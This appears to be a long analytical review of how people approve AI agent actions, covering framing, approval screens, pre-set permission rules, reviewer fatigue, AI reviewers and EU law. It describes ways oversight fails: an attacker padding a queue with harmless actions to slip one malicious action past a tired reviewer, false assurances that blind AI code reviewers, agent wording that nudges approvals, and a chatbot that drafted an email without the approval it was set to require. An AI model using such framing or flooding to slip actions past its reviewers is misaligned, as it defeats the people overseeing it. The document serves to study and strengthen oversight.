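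Current products show reviewers much less than this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems, 15 of which ask people to approve actions as the agent works. Most of these requests are for single commands, and the reviewer typically sees only the raw command or a bare question such as "Allow this action?" Some systems show more, such as side-by-side views of file changes, but mainly for edits and plans. None of the 21 systems lets users mark data as trusted or untrusted and then follow those labels through the agent's work, which would be the feature most similar to the ledger's ancestry record.

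Besides the action awaiting approval, a useful screen would list what the system has already approved on the reviewer's behalf, since some actions are never shown to her. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though they had set it to "Needs approval". A draft does little harm, and the product may have changed since then, but a reviewer who believes she sees every such action will misjudge what her approvals cover.

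### Arguments for both answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people judge a model's answers more accurately when they read the case against them as well as the case for them. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and its initial answers were right on three of the four questions. Everyone could question the model, but half first read an argument it had written for each of the two answers.

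The arguments made people defer less to the model. The odds they gave the model's answer rose roughly threefold during the task, compared with fivefold for people who didn't see the arguments. Overall accuracy was 73 per cent with the arguments and 69 per cent without them, but the preregistered test showed no significant benefit. The model alone scored 75 per cent.

An exploratory analysis found that people who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, with no matching loss when it was right. This is the most interesting result for approvals, because a reviewer is there to catch the agent's mistakes. The researchers hadn't planned the test in advance, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate on average. Recchia and colleagues think this happened because the other group deferred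 confidently to a model that was usually right. With an agent that is right 98 per cent of the time, such deference would look even better on average, but reviewers would approve the rare failures.

Participants in this study couldn't look anything up. In a second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes to research each one online. They saw GPT-4's answer first, and half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they research. The suggestions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73 per cent with them and 74 per cent without. Experts judged only about 40 per cent of the suggestions likely to guide a non-expert's research productively.

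More worryingly, doing research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers even when these were wrong. People may have counted every claim they could confirm as support for the conclusion. The office manager could make the same mistake after checking that the disk was nearly full and the backups were old. Both claims are true, but she still wouldn't know whether she could do without the accounts. Links to evidence help only if they lead to the facts that could change her decision. Whether she sees those facts before or after the agent's recommendation may also matter.

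### A neutral display is still a frame

Having software write a plain statement of the facts doesn't eliminate framing, because someone still has to choose which facts come first, which effects to mention and which words to use. The ledger's statement about the invoices names the "approved auditor", which is accurate and slightly reassuring. "The auditor would receive individual invoice rows" is just as accurate but sounds more serious. Position matters too. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight as spot-checking rather than full review, so reviewers will often give most of their attention to whatever sits above the buttons.

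A fixed template still has an advantage over wording that the agent writes, because it describes harmful and harmless deletions in the same way. If the template is too reassuring, reviewers will probably be more lenient towards all deletions, and the organisation can correct that by making the wording more cautionary. An agent could use reassuring wording only for harmful deletions, and the organisation couldn't correct that with a general adjustment.

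Another option is to show two descriptions of the same action side by side. The office manager would see both "Free up 400 GB of storage" and "Permanently delete the only copies of the backups", each followed by the remaining facts. Unlike arguments for and against approval, the second description adds no new claims. Seeing both would let her notice whether her inclination changes with the wording, which is hard to do with only one version. It would also do some of the rewording that training tells her to do in her head.

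There seem to be no tests of showing reviewers two descriptions of the same agent action before they approve it, and there are reasons to expect only a modest effect. A reviewer who notices that her answer changes between descriptions may not know which answer to trust, or may not see the change as a problem. One description still has to come first, and a tired reviewer may read only that one. Doubling the text of every request would also tire more reviewers. If the agent writes both descriptions, it may write a weak second one.

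The software could build descriptions of both the benefit and the loss from the independent record, and show them only for actions that can't be undone. A simpler version puts both in one sentence: "This frees 400 GB by permanently deleting the only copies of the backups from before 1 March." The disease problem gives this some support, because the framing effect changes when the certain option states both how many people will be saved and how many will die.

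## When and by what procedure should a reviewer decide?

Even when the screen is accurate and complete, the procedure determines whether the reviewer forms her own view before reading the agent's argument, what happens if she doesn't answer, which decisions she makes in advance, how many requests reach her and whether anyone checks her work. Letting software decide the clear cases is the change with the best experimental support. Asking the reviewer for a first judgement before showing her the agent's argument targets framing more directly, but the evidence for it comes from other fields. Rules written in advance help only if they settle some decisions, and most of the rules in a recent experiment with agents didn't.

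### Judging the facts before reading the agent's case

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think for themselves before they accept an AI's answer. One version asks for the person's decision before showing the AI's recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared steps of this kind with simply explaining the AI's recommendations. The forcing steps significantly reduced over-reliance, but people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. People who enjoy demanding thinking also benefited more than others.

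An organisation that adds such a step should therefore expect complaints, and some reviewers will gain little from it. Complaints matter because users can often switch off approval prompts, and many already do.

Forensic science has a stricter procedure, in which examiners work from the evidence to the suspect. A fingerprint examiner who studies the suspect's print first may then "find" the same features in a blurred print from the crime scene. *Biased and Biasing* notes that the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on working from evidence to suspect partly because of criticism of the circular reasoning behind its mistaken identification of a man called Mayfield.

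Linear sequential unmasking turns that order into a rule. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes it, examiners record the distinctive features of the crime-scene evidence before they see any material from the suspect. After seeing it, they may revise their first analysis only within limits and must document any change. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that also orders the other information an examiner needs, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

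This procedure addresses a bias that is easy to produce. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a perpetrator's face with three possible matches. They judged a face more similar if they read that the technology had given it a high similarity score, although the scores were random. All the candidates were presumably innocent, yet 74 per cent of participants in this task identified one of them as the perpetrator. The experiment didn't test whether unmasking would have helped, but it gives a good reason to keep a risk score off the screen until the reviewer has looked at the facts.

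An approval request differs from a fingerprint in one respect. The reviewer can't judge before she knows what the agent proposes, because the proposal is what she is judging. The software can still hold back the agent's reasons and recommendation. For the backup deletion, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The screen shows the office manager's own instruction and the server's list of what the deletion would destroy.
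2. She records a provisional answer and a few words on what the company would lose.
3. The screen then reveals the agent's message about the full disk and tonight's jobs.
4. She may change her answer, but to go from "block" to "approve" she must give a reason that a colleague could check.

The agent's message can no longer shape her first reading of the facts, but it can still change her mind in step 3. Sometimes it should, because the jobs may really need the space.

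Delaying information does less harm than withholding it. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports a persistent objection that crime labs should not restrict what examiners see, because context makes their decisions more accurate. It answers with an analysis by Thompson, in which irrelevant information that lowers an examiner's threshold for declaring a match can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. An agent's reasons mix relevant facts with advocacy, and nobody can reliably separate the two in advance, so it makes sense to show the reasons later. This extra step would be too slow for someone who answers hundreds of prompts a day, so it suits payments, deletions and messages to outsiders better than edits to a draft.

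### A choice with no pre-selected answer

Under active choice, the reviewer must pick "Approve" or "Block" herself, with neither option highlighted or preselected. There seem to be no experiments on active choice in agent approvals, so the case for it rests on how strongly defaults affect people's choices in other settings.

Defaults can also help. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) uses data from a game in which people choose between baskets of hidden prizes and spend points to look inside. In some rounds, the game offered a default basket, the one that would be worth the most if all prizes had equal value. People earned about 175 points in those rounds and 161 in the others. Random play earns 150 and perfect play about 184. That default contained information about the round, whereas a pre-selected "Approve" is the same for every request and so gives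 the office manager no information about the backups.

Even without a pre-selected option, the system needs a default for when the reviewer never answers. If, as assumed earlier, 2 per cent of requests are harmful and each wrong approval takes ten hours to repair, treating silence as approval leads to an average of 12 minutes of repair work per request. Holding requests instead delays the legitimate 98 per cent, so it is better unless each delay wastes more than about 12 minutes of work. If a harmful action takes only ten minutes to undo, the average repair time falls to 12 seconds per request, and holding is usually worse.

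That arithmetic supports a suggestion in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that reversible actions could go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels. The countdown makes approval the default, so the software, not the agent, should decide which actions are reversible.

Approving an action should take as much effort as blocking it. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers who had to type a correction to reject an answer let more wrong answers through. If reviewers must give a reason to block an action, they should also have to give one of the same length to approve it.

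### Rules that participants wrote in advance

The permission study tested a more ambitious idea, in which people decide before any request arrives. After exclusions, its participants were 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry, recruited in August 2026. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of email, an airport trip and follow-up tasks. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's goals and 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task. The overreach included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

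One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided on only ten actions, including all seven overreach actions, because a model had allowed the other eight in advance. Before the day began, the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | Automated review | Wrote rules |
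|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, participants who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time over an 18-action day.

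The rules themselves did little harm. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and "never" rules stopped 31. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach requests back to participants, who approved 133 of them. In the private-information category, every action was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking anything legitimate, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known that every action would be overreach when they wrote the rule, and it may have seemed prudent to keep the option of approving some requests.

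### Why "ask" leaves the decision open to framing

Suppose the office manager writes "never delete the only copy of an accounting record from the past year". She decides this when there is no full disk, deadline or message from the agent. If she writes "ask me about deletions" instead, she postpones the decision until she is reading the agent's message.

This has a simple consequence for the framing shift. Requests under "allow" and "never" get the same answer however the agent describes them, so

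overall framing shift = share of requests under "ask" × framing shift at the prompt

In the study, 199 of 245 overreach actions, or 81 per cent, fell under "ask". If a friendlier description raised approval at the prompt by 10 points, it would raise approval overall by about 8. The rules would have removed less than a fifth of the effect. (The study kept its descriptions constant and so didn't measure a framing shift.)

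Wording can also influence the rules. The study notes that "ask" can look like a cautious compromise because it sits between two extremes. It recommends showing people examples of the requests that an "ask" rule would send back to them, and suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient after several approvals. An organisation can examine four or even forty rules much more carefully than thousands of requests.

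Software must also recognise which rule applies. The study separately tested a classifier that reads a tool's name, description and input format. When the researcher simulated "never" rules, the classifier failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. A tool's maker writes its description, so framing could still influence the classifier.

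### What the permission study can't show

The study first assigned participants to the three groups at random, then added people only to the rule-writing group because it was too small. The result doesn't depend on these additions. The original sample had just 16 rule writers, and the gap between them and people who approved each action was 25.0 points.

The three designs also differ in several ways, including when people decide and how many prompts they see. The experiment compares complete designs, so it can't show that writing rules made people more lenient.

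At the prompt, rule writers approved 66.8 per cent of overreach requests, against 40.3 per cent for people who decided on each action. But people who decided on each action saw all seven overreach requests, while rule writers saw only those they had put under "ask". The most cautious rule writers may have chosen "never" and so been left out of the count. If we count every automatic block as a refusal and every automatic execution as an approval, rule writers let through 148 of 245 overreach actions, or 60.4 per cent. Selection of this kind would therefore explain only about 6 points of the 26-point gap.

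That leaves the cause unknown. Perhaps people who have written rules feel protected by them and relax, but participants reported high control under all three designs.

The seven actions also may not all have deserved blocking. One was a request to call the airport and confirm the flight. In each group, at least 84 per cent of the participants who saw this request approved it, and many would probably welcome such a call in real life. The other six are better examples of overreach, and rule writers approved each of them more often than either other group did. No real money or data was at stake.

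### Sending fewer requests to people

Reviewing more requests can make an agent less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. Turan (2026) explores this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. Turan labelled each action as safe, needing approval, or needing to be blocked.

The labels are contestable. Three reviewers who labelled the same actions reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. This statistic measures agreement beyond chance:

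κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Zero means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.52 is moderate. But the reviewers were language-model personas, Turan's stand-ins for people. The "pragmatic" persona called 87 of the actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. The result suggests that an organisation should write down what counts as risky before it measures anyone's mistakes, but it doesn't show how often human reviewers disagree.

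Turan then simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. With each further review, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points, down to a floor of 20 per cent. When C is 25, sending every action to this reviewer lets 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64 per cent of actions, chosen by an automated risk score, lets 42 per cent through.

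Asking a reviewer to check a low-risk request can let through more harm than it prevents. Suppose a request has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful and the reviewer would catch 80 per cent of harmful requests at that point. Reviewing it prevents 0.008 harmful actions on average. If the review also lowers the reviewer's catch rate by 2 percentage points for the rest of the day, and one harmful request arrives in that time, an extra 0.02 harmful actions get through on average.

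An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, when a system sent 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless actions. A system that sent 26 per cent stopped the attack every time until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions.

These figures come from the assumed fatigue curve, so they aren't evidence about people. The decline among Anthropic's testers supports the direction of the simulated effect, but they missed most planted commands even early in a session, so a realistic reviewer would start far below the simulation's perfect score.

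### Letting software decide the clear cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment, led from MIT, in which people judged whether statements were true with the help of GPT-4o's probability that each one was. The researchers had calibrated the probabilities, so that about 70 per cent of statements rated at 70 per cent were true.

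In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. On statements the AI rated at 50 per cent, where following it would have been a coin toss, people were right 62 per cent of the time. But when the AI put the probability below 33 or above 69 per cent, people who saw its estimate did worse than if they had followed it. They also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was certain than when it was 50 per cent.

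A second stage tested policies based on these results.

| Who decided | Did people see the AI's estimate? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, for every statement | No | 68.9% |
| People, for every statement | Yes | 72.3% |
| AI, for every statement | n/a | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Yes | 74.9% |

Letting the AI decide the clear cases and people decide the rest worked better than either people with AI help or the AI alone. Showing people the AI's estimate for the remaining cases made no reliable difference. A reviewer who gets only the doubtful requests could therefore judge them without seeing the AI's opinion and lose very little.

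Agarwal and colleagues traced the errors mainly to overconfidence. People gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but relied too heavily on what they had found themselves. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29 per cent were true. Reviewers who are asked to commit to a first judgement may likewise hold on to it too firmly, though the experiment didn't test that order.

Three differences limit how far this applies to approvals. First, the experiment counted every error equally. In Turan's main scheme, the penalty is 50 for letting through an action that should be blocked and 1 for sending a safe one to a person. If we ignore the middle category, software should approve an action by itself only when the chance that it should be blocked is below 1 in 50. That requires it to be more than 98 per cent sure, while the fact-checking AI took over at roughly 70 per cent. Turan's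 automated guard couldn't meet that standard on the hard cases, and the policy that gave it the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything to a person.

Second, Agarwal and colleagues assume that the wording of the AI's message has no effect. They gave people only probabilities, partly to avoid framing effects, so their results can't show what happens when an agent adds a paragraph of reasons. Third, the AI judging the statements had no stake in the answer. An organisation needs a risk estimate that the agent can't raise or lower by describing its action differently.

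The right division also changes as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, the best policy would still send some statements to people but be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. They calculated this from their earlier data, without a new experiment.

### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first account

Two reviewers can catch more than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose an action needs both to approve it, each has an unsafe approval rate of U, and r is the correlation between their decisions on harmful requests. The chance that both approve a harmful request is

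U² + r × U × (1 − U)

With the best screen in the consent-ledger experiment, the approval rates were 24 per cent for harmful requests and 86 per cent for legitimate ones. If two reviewers with these rates must both approve a request and their decisions are independent, the rates fall to 6 per cent and 74 per cent. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.5, the rates fall to 15 per cent and 80 per cent, and with a correlation of 1 the second reviewer adds nothing. Requiring a second approval therefore blocks more legitimate requests as well as taking another person's time, so it is easier to justify for actions that nobody can undo.

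A shared description pushes both reviewers in the same direction, which makes their answers more correlated. Telling the second reviewer the first reviewer's answer has the same effect. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a study in which fingerprint examiners tended to abandon their own earlier match after hearing that a previous evaluation had wrongly found a match. It also cites a systematic review that found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, in which confirmation bias had an influence.

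The second reviewer should therefore work from the user's instruction and the server's record, without seeing the agent's message or the first reviewer's decision. If the reviewers disagree, a third person can look at both accounts. This is an inference from forensic work, because there seem to be no tests of double review for agent actions. Each reviewer might check less carefully because someone else is checking, which would reduce the benefit.

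### Can an AI be the second reviewer?

An AI reviewer costs little to run and doesn't tire, and Anthropic's automated check caught far more of the planted commands than its human testers did. But presentation affects language models too, sometimes more than it affects people.

Cherep and colleagues gave the basket game to eight models in their 2025 preprint and to fourteen in the version published in 2026. Dolan reports in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (2026) that people accepted the default basket about 88 per cent of the time, while several models accepted it 99 to 100 per cent of the time. The default was usually a good basket, which makes the models' higher acceptance rate less of a fault. In the preprint, several models earned about 180 points with it, slightly more than people did.

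The other nudges are better evidence. When the game made unhelpful information cheaper to reveal, people used it 57 per cent of the time, while most models used it 83 to 100 per cent of the time. Many models also accepted randomly chosen suggestions more often than people did. Models that reasoned more were harder to mislead, but Dolan reports an estimate that robust agents could cost 30 to 100 times as much to run.

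More reasoning doesn't protect against every nudge. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* ran 21,600 simulated grocery choices with six newer models. Setting the models to reason more weakened the effect of defaults, mainly in the larger models, but strengthened the influence of what other shoppers had supposedly chosen, mainly in the smaller ones. An AI reviewer that ignores a pre-selected "Approve" might still give weight to a line saying that colleagues approved the last forty requests. However, in both studies the models made choices themselves rather than reviewing requests.

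In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked eleven model configurations to review code for security flaws, and attached notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were fabricated. A false assurance stated that the code contained a safety check that was missing, and a false alarm stated that an existing check was missing.

Models detected up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws when given false assurances than when given true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. In its answers, one model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false assurances. It looked for the check after an alarm, but seemed to take an assurance as a reason to stop looking. Neither kind of note affected a model that called nearly everything vulnerable.

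An agent's approval request consists largely of assurances, such as "the safest to remove". An AI reviewer that reads them may accept the claims that most need checking.

Telling the model to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64 to 82 per cent on the first set of code, but on new code the gain was 7 points and could have been due to chance. Asking the model for a verdict before it saw the notes, the machine equivalent of cognitive forcing, did little against false assurances.

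Checking each claim separately worked better. deepseek-chat first compared every claim in the notes with the code, then audited the code in a second call, using a list of the claims that the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of flawed and repaired functions, this raised detection under false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model's 6-point gain wasn't statistically significant. The models could often spot false assurances when that was their only task. In a separate test, deepseek-chat refuted 76 per cent of them.

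For the backup request, an AI could check each of the agent's claims, including the one about tonight's jobs, against the server's record and report which ones the record supports. If this AI used a different model from the agent, it would probably share fewer of the agent's mistakes, though Liu and Gao found the same weakness in models from several vendors. The office manager should see the report only after she has recorded her own first answer, because otherwise it becomes one more recommendation that can anchor her.

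## Is it better to train reviewers or to change how they decide?

Most organisations should probably start by changing how reviewers decide. A screen or rule doesn't fade from memory after a few weeks, as training can, and some procedures still work when the reviewer is tired. But a procedure covers only what its designers foresaw, and whoever controls it can weaken it without telling reviewers. Training is most useful for requests the procedure doesn't cover, and for preserving the knowledge reviewers need under any procedure.

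### Boosting and nudging

Psychologists have long debated a more general version of this choice. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) distinguishes steering people's behaviour from building their competence. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, as when a screen pre-selects "Block". A boost gives people a skill they can use themselves, such as rewording a request before answering it. One way to tell them apart is to remove the intervention. Reviewers should stop being swayed towards "Block" once the screen no longer pre-selects it, but those who have learned to reword requests can keep doing so.

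*A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) divides remedies for bias into those that modify the person and those that modify the environment. A change to the environment can either suit the way people already think or push them to think harder. The consent ledger mostly suits the way reviewers already think, because it puts the user's restriction and the action's effect on the screen. Asking reviewers for a provisional answer before showing them the agent's case pushes them to think harder.

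Decision scaffolds include more than nudges. A rule that blocks a deletion outright removes the reviewer's choice rather than steering it, and a second reviewer adds another person's judgement.

People usually argue for boosting because it respects autonomy. Boosts need people's cooperation, whereas a nudge can work without their noticing and relies on a designer who knows what is good for them. Supporters of nudging reply that few people have the time to learn to counter every bias. The autonomy argument is weaker for approval requests. The office manager is protecting her company's accounts, not choosing her own pension, so her employer has good reason to constrain her. But the worry about the designer is stronger, because the designer may be the company that sells the agent.

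### Comparisons on the same task

We can't rank the two remedies by comparing effect sizes, because the experiments measured different things. None of the training experiments by Morewedge and colleagues and Sellier and colleagues tested a redesigned screen, and the consent-ledger experiment included no training. AI-trained physicians did better with on-screen accuracy cues, so such cues can help even trained reviewers. But that trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much the training contributed.

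*Improving Hand Hygiene in Hospitals*, by Van Roekel, Reinhard and Grimmelikhuijsen, compares the two approaches directly, though in a field far from AI oversight. The researchers tested a reworded message (a nudge) and a lesson in understanding risk (a boost) on nurses in three wards over four weeks. Both improved hand hygiene. The nudge had the stronger immediate effect, while the boost's effect held for a week after the researchers removed it. They call that difference tentative, and three wards are too few to rule out that other differences between the wards explain the results.

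A good test in agent oversight would randomly assign reviewers to receive training, a new screen, both, or neither. It would measure how often each group approves unsafe and legitimate actions, then measure again some weeks later with the old screen restored. It would also show whether trained reviewers gain less from the new screen than untrained ones, in which case an organisation might not need to pay for both.

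### Unfamiliar requests, long shifts and lost skill

Without such a test, we have to compare the remedies by how they work. A screen that takes its facts from an independent record removes the agent's wording, so it protects the reviewer even from a new kind of framing, whereas training has to prepare her to recognise it. But if the action is new and has an effect that the record doesn't track, training gives her the better chance of noticing it.

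Scaffolds should lose less of their effect than training over a long shift, because some of them don't depend on the reviewer's effort. A rule that blocks payments to unknown accounts works just as well when the reviewer is tired. Training does depend on effort, and so do some scaffolds. If reviewers have to write down their own view, for example, a tired one can type "looks fine" every time.

Training is the better remedy for loss of skill, because reviewers need to practise the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they must take over. Someone who starts a new kind of work with an agent may never acquire the skill. A better approval screen doesn't fix this, and one that spares reviewers most decisions could make it worse.

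### Cost per decision

Whether training or a slower screen takes less time depends on the number of requests, because training time is fixed and the screen adds time to every request. In the consent-ledger experiment, the median decision took 16.9 seconds longer with the ledger than with the plain prompt. The office manager handles forty requests a week, or 480 in twelve weeks, so the ledger would add about 2 hours and 15 minutes to her work over that period. The debiasing game took about an hour, and its effects on other biases partly lasted for twelve weeks.

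If 2 per cent of her requests are harmful, she would see about ten harmful ones in that time. At the experiment's rates, the ledger would stop three more of them than the plain prompt, taking about 45 extra minutes for each of the three. An hour of training would stop as many for the time spent if it lowered her unsafe approval rate by about 14 percentage points. Nobody has measured training's effect on approvals, but the Paris students chose the worse option 13 points less often after training. With ten times as many requests, training would need to lower the rate by only 1.4 points to match the ledger.

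This comparison leaves out the cost of building the ledger, the legitimate requests that either remedy leads the reviewer to block, and any extra time a trained reviewer spends checking. It also applies only to scaffolds that slow people down. Software that settles the clear cases saves reviewers time, so an organisation with thousands of requests a week should usually start with that software.

### When the vendor also designs the approval screen

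Suppose the company that sells the office manager's agent also designs her approval screen. It wants customers to complete more tasks, so it tests a version with a highlighted "Approve" button and a shorter description. The new version raises reviewers' approval rate from 10 to 30 per cent for harmful requests and from 90 to 95 per cent for legitimate ones. If 2 per cent of requests are harmful, the overall approval rate rises from 88.4 to 93.7 per cent.

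The vendor sees customers finishing more work with fewer interruptions, so it gives everyone the new screen. Nobody at the vendor meant to weaken the review, but reviewers now approve three times as many harmful requests. The office manager's employer may never find out, because it didn't run the test and has only the vendor's logs.

Training gives reviewers some protection against framing and default effects, since they keep what they have learned whichever screen they use. The protection is weaker if the vendor that designed the screen also wrote the course.

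A vendor can use the same control to improve oversight. Anthropic, for example, makes both Claude Code and the automated check that, by its own figures, outperformed human testers. But customers can't easily verify such figures. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, that "auditability should not depend on vendor goodwill". They advise organisations to secure access to logs and the right to an independent assessment before adopting an agent. An organisation could also insist on approving any change to the defaults or the request template. An organisation that can't get these terms has a strong reason to put more into training and its own records.

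### An inventory that combines both remedies

Mitchell and colleagues don't choose between training and scaffolds. Their inventory divides measures for developers and for organisations that deploy agents into six categories.

| Category | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Ask what evidence would change the reviewer's mind | How she decides |
| Decision design | Present related actions as one batch | What she decides on, and when |
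| Behavioural monitoring | Check whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same | What the organisation knows about her reviews |
| Trainings and exercises | Have her do the task regularly without AI | Her own judgement |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforce breaks and rotate reviewers | How tired she is |
| Role design | Choose reviewers who don't benefit from approval | Who reviews, and what they gain |

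Changes to workload and roles don't fit neatly into either category. A break, for example, doesn't train the reviewer or change what she sees on her screen, but it may be the easiest improvement to make. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotations, separate roles, planted errors and audits don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the moment of decision, so they remain useful as that judgement deteriorates.

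Monitoring reviewers has drawbacks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know that someone is timing them might also leave requests open longer without reading them more carefully.

The inventory draws on research into automation and human-computer interaction, but some of its measures are new proposals. It also doesn't estimate how much each measure would help, so an organisation with a small budget can't use it to decide which to adopt first.

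### Will people adapt, or will better tools suffice?

One objection to this effort is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives users results to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They cite users' reports of fading attention and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

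The most convincing part of the reply is that people who use a search engine soon see whether a page was useful, while reviewers rarely get such feedback. The essay study is much weaker evidence because it didn't test whether people became worse at catching an agent's errors.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that reviewers only need better explanations, traces and logs. Their inventory includes such tools. But they argue that explanations can be wrong or anchor reviewers' judgments, and that no interface fully eliminates fatigue during a long session or gives reviewers expertise they lack.

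This is a good argument against tools that only show people more information. It is less persuasive against tools that make some of the decisions, because software that reliably blocks clear violations reduces the work that tires reviewers. But reviewers would still have to decide the unclear cases, which need the most expertise.

### Responsibility without the means to exercise it

When OpenAI introduced an agent mode in ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". Passi and Singh argue that such promises make users responsible for agents they have no practical way to supervise. They say effective oversight has four components: knowing what the agent can and can't do, observing what it does, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time. In the systems they observed, builders emphasised intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier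 to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

Observing agents is difficult even in a small task. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking their work would have meant reading 7,230 words. A user who can't realistically do that may still get the blame for a mistake. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who are held responsible for failures that other people's decisions helped to cause.

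Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory also shows why reviewers need both training and scaffolds. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group average, so the answer fell within the accepted range.

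The researchers found the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. They needed a record of its steps and enough knowledge of the laboratory's methods to notice that a step was missing. An expert who saw only the final number would have missed the error, and a novice might have missed it even with the full record. This is a single case, so it can't show how often reviewers need both.

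Passi and Singh conclude that builders and deployers should share the work of oversight. Builders should, for example, let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Deployers should give reviewers time and training, and decide who may halt an agent or revoke its access. This argument fits with that of Mitchell and colleagues but doesn't independently support it, because Samir Passi co-wrote both publications.

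### How EU law divides the task

The European Union's AI Act also divides responsibility between the provider that develops a high-risk system and the deployer that uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to interpret its output, override it and intervene in its operation. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support".

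Neither duty applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed both. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, so some poor approval screens could remain in use for years.

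A weaker duty already covers AI systems more widely. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that providers and deployers must act to improve their staff's AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that they now only have to take measures to support it. Deployers of high-risk systems must still make sure that the people overseeing them are competent. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk, but one that tidies a file server probably isn't, so the office manager would get only the literacy measures.

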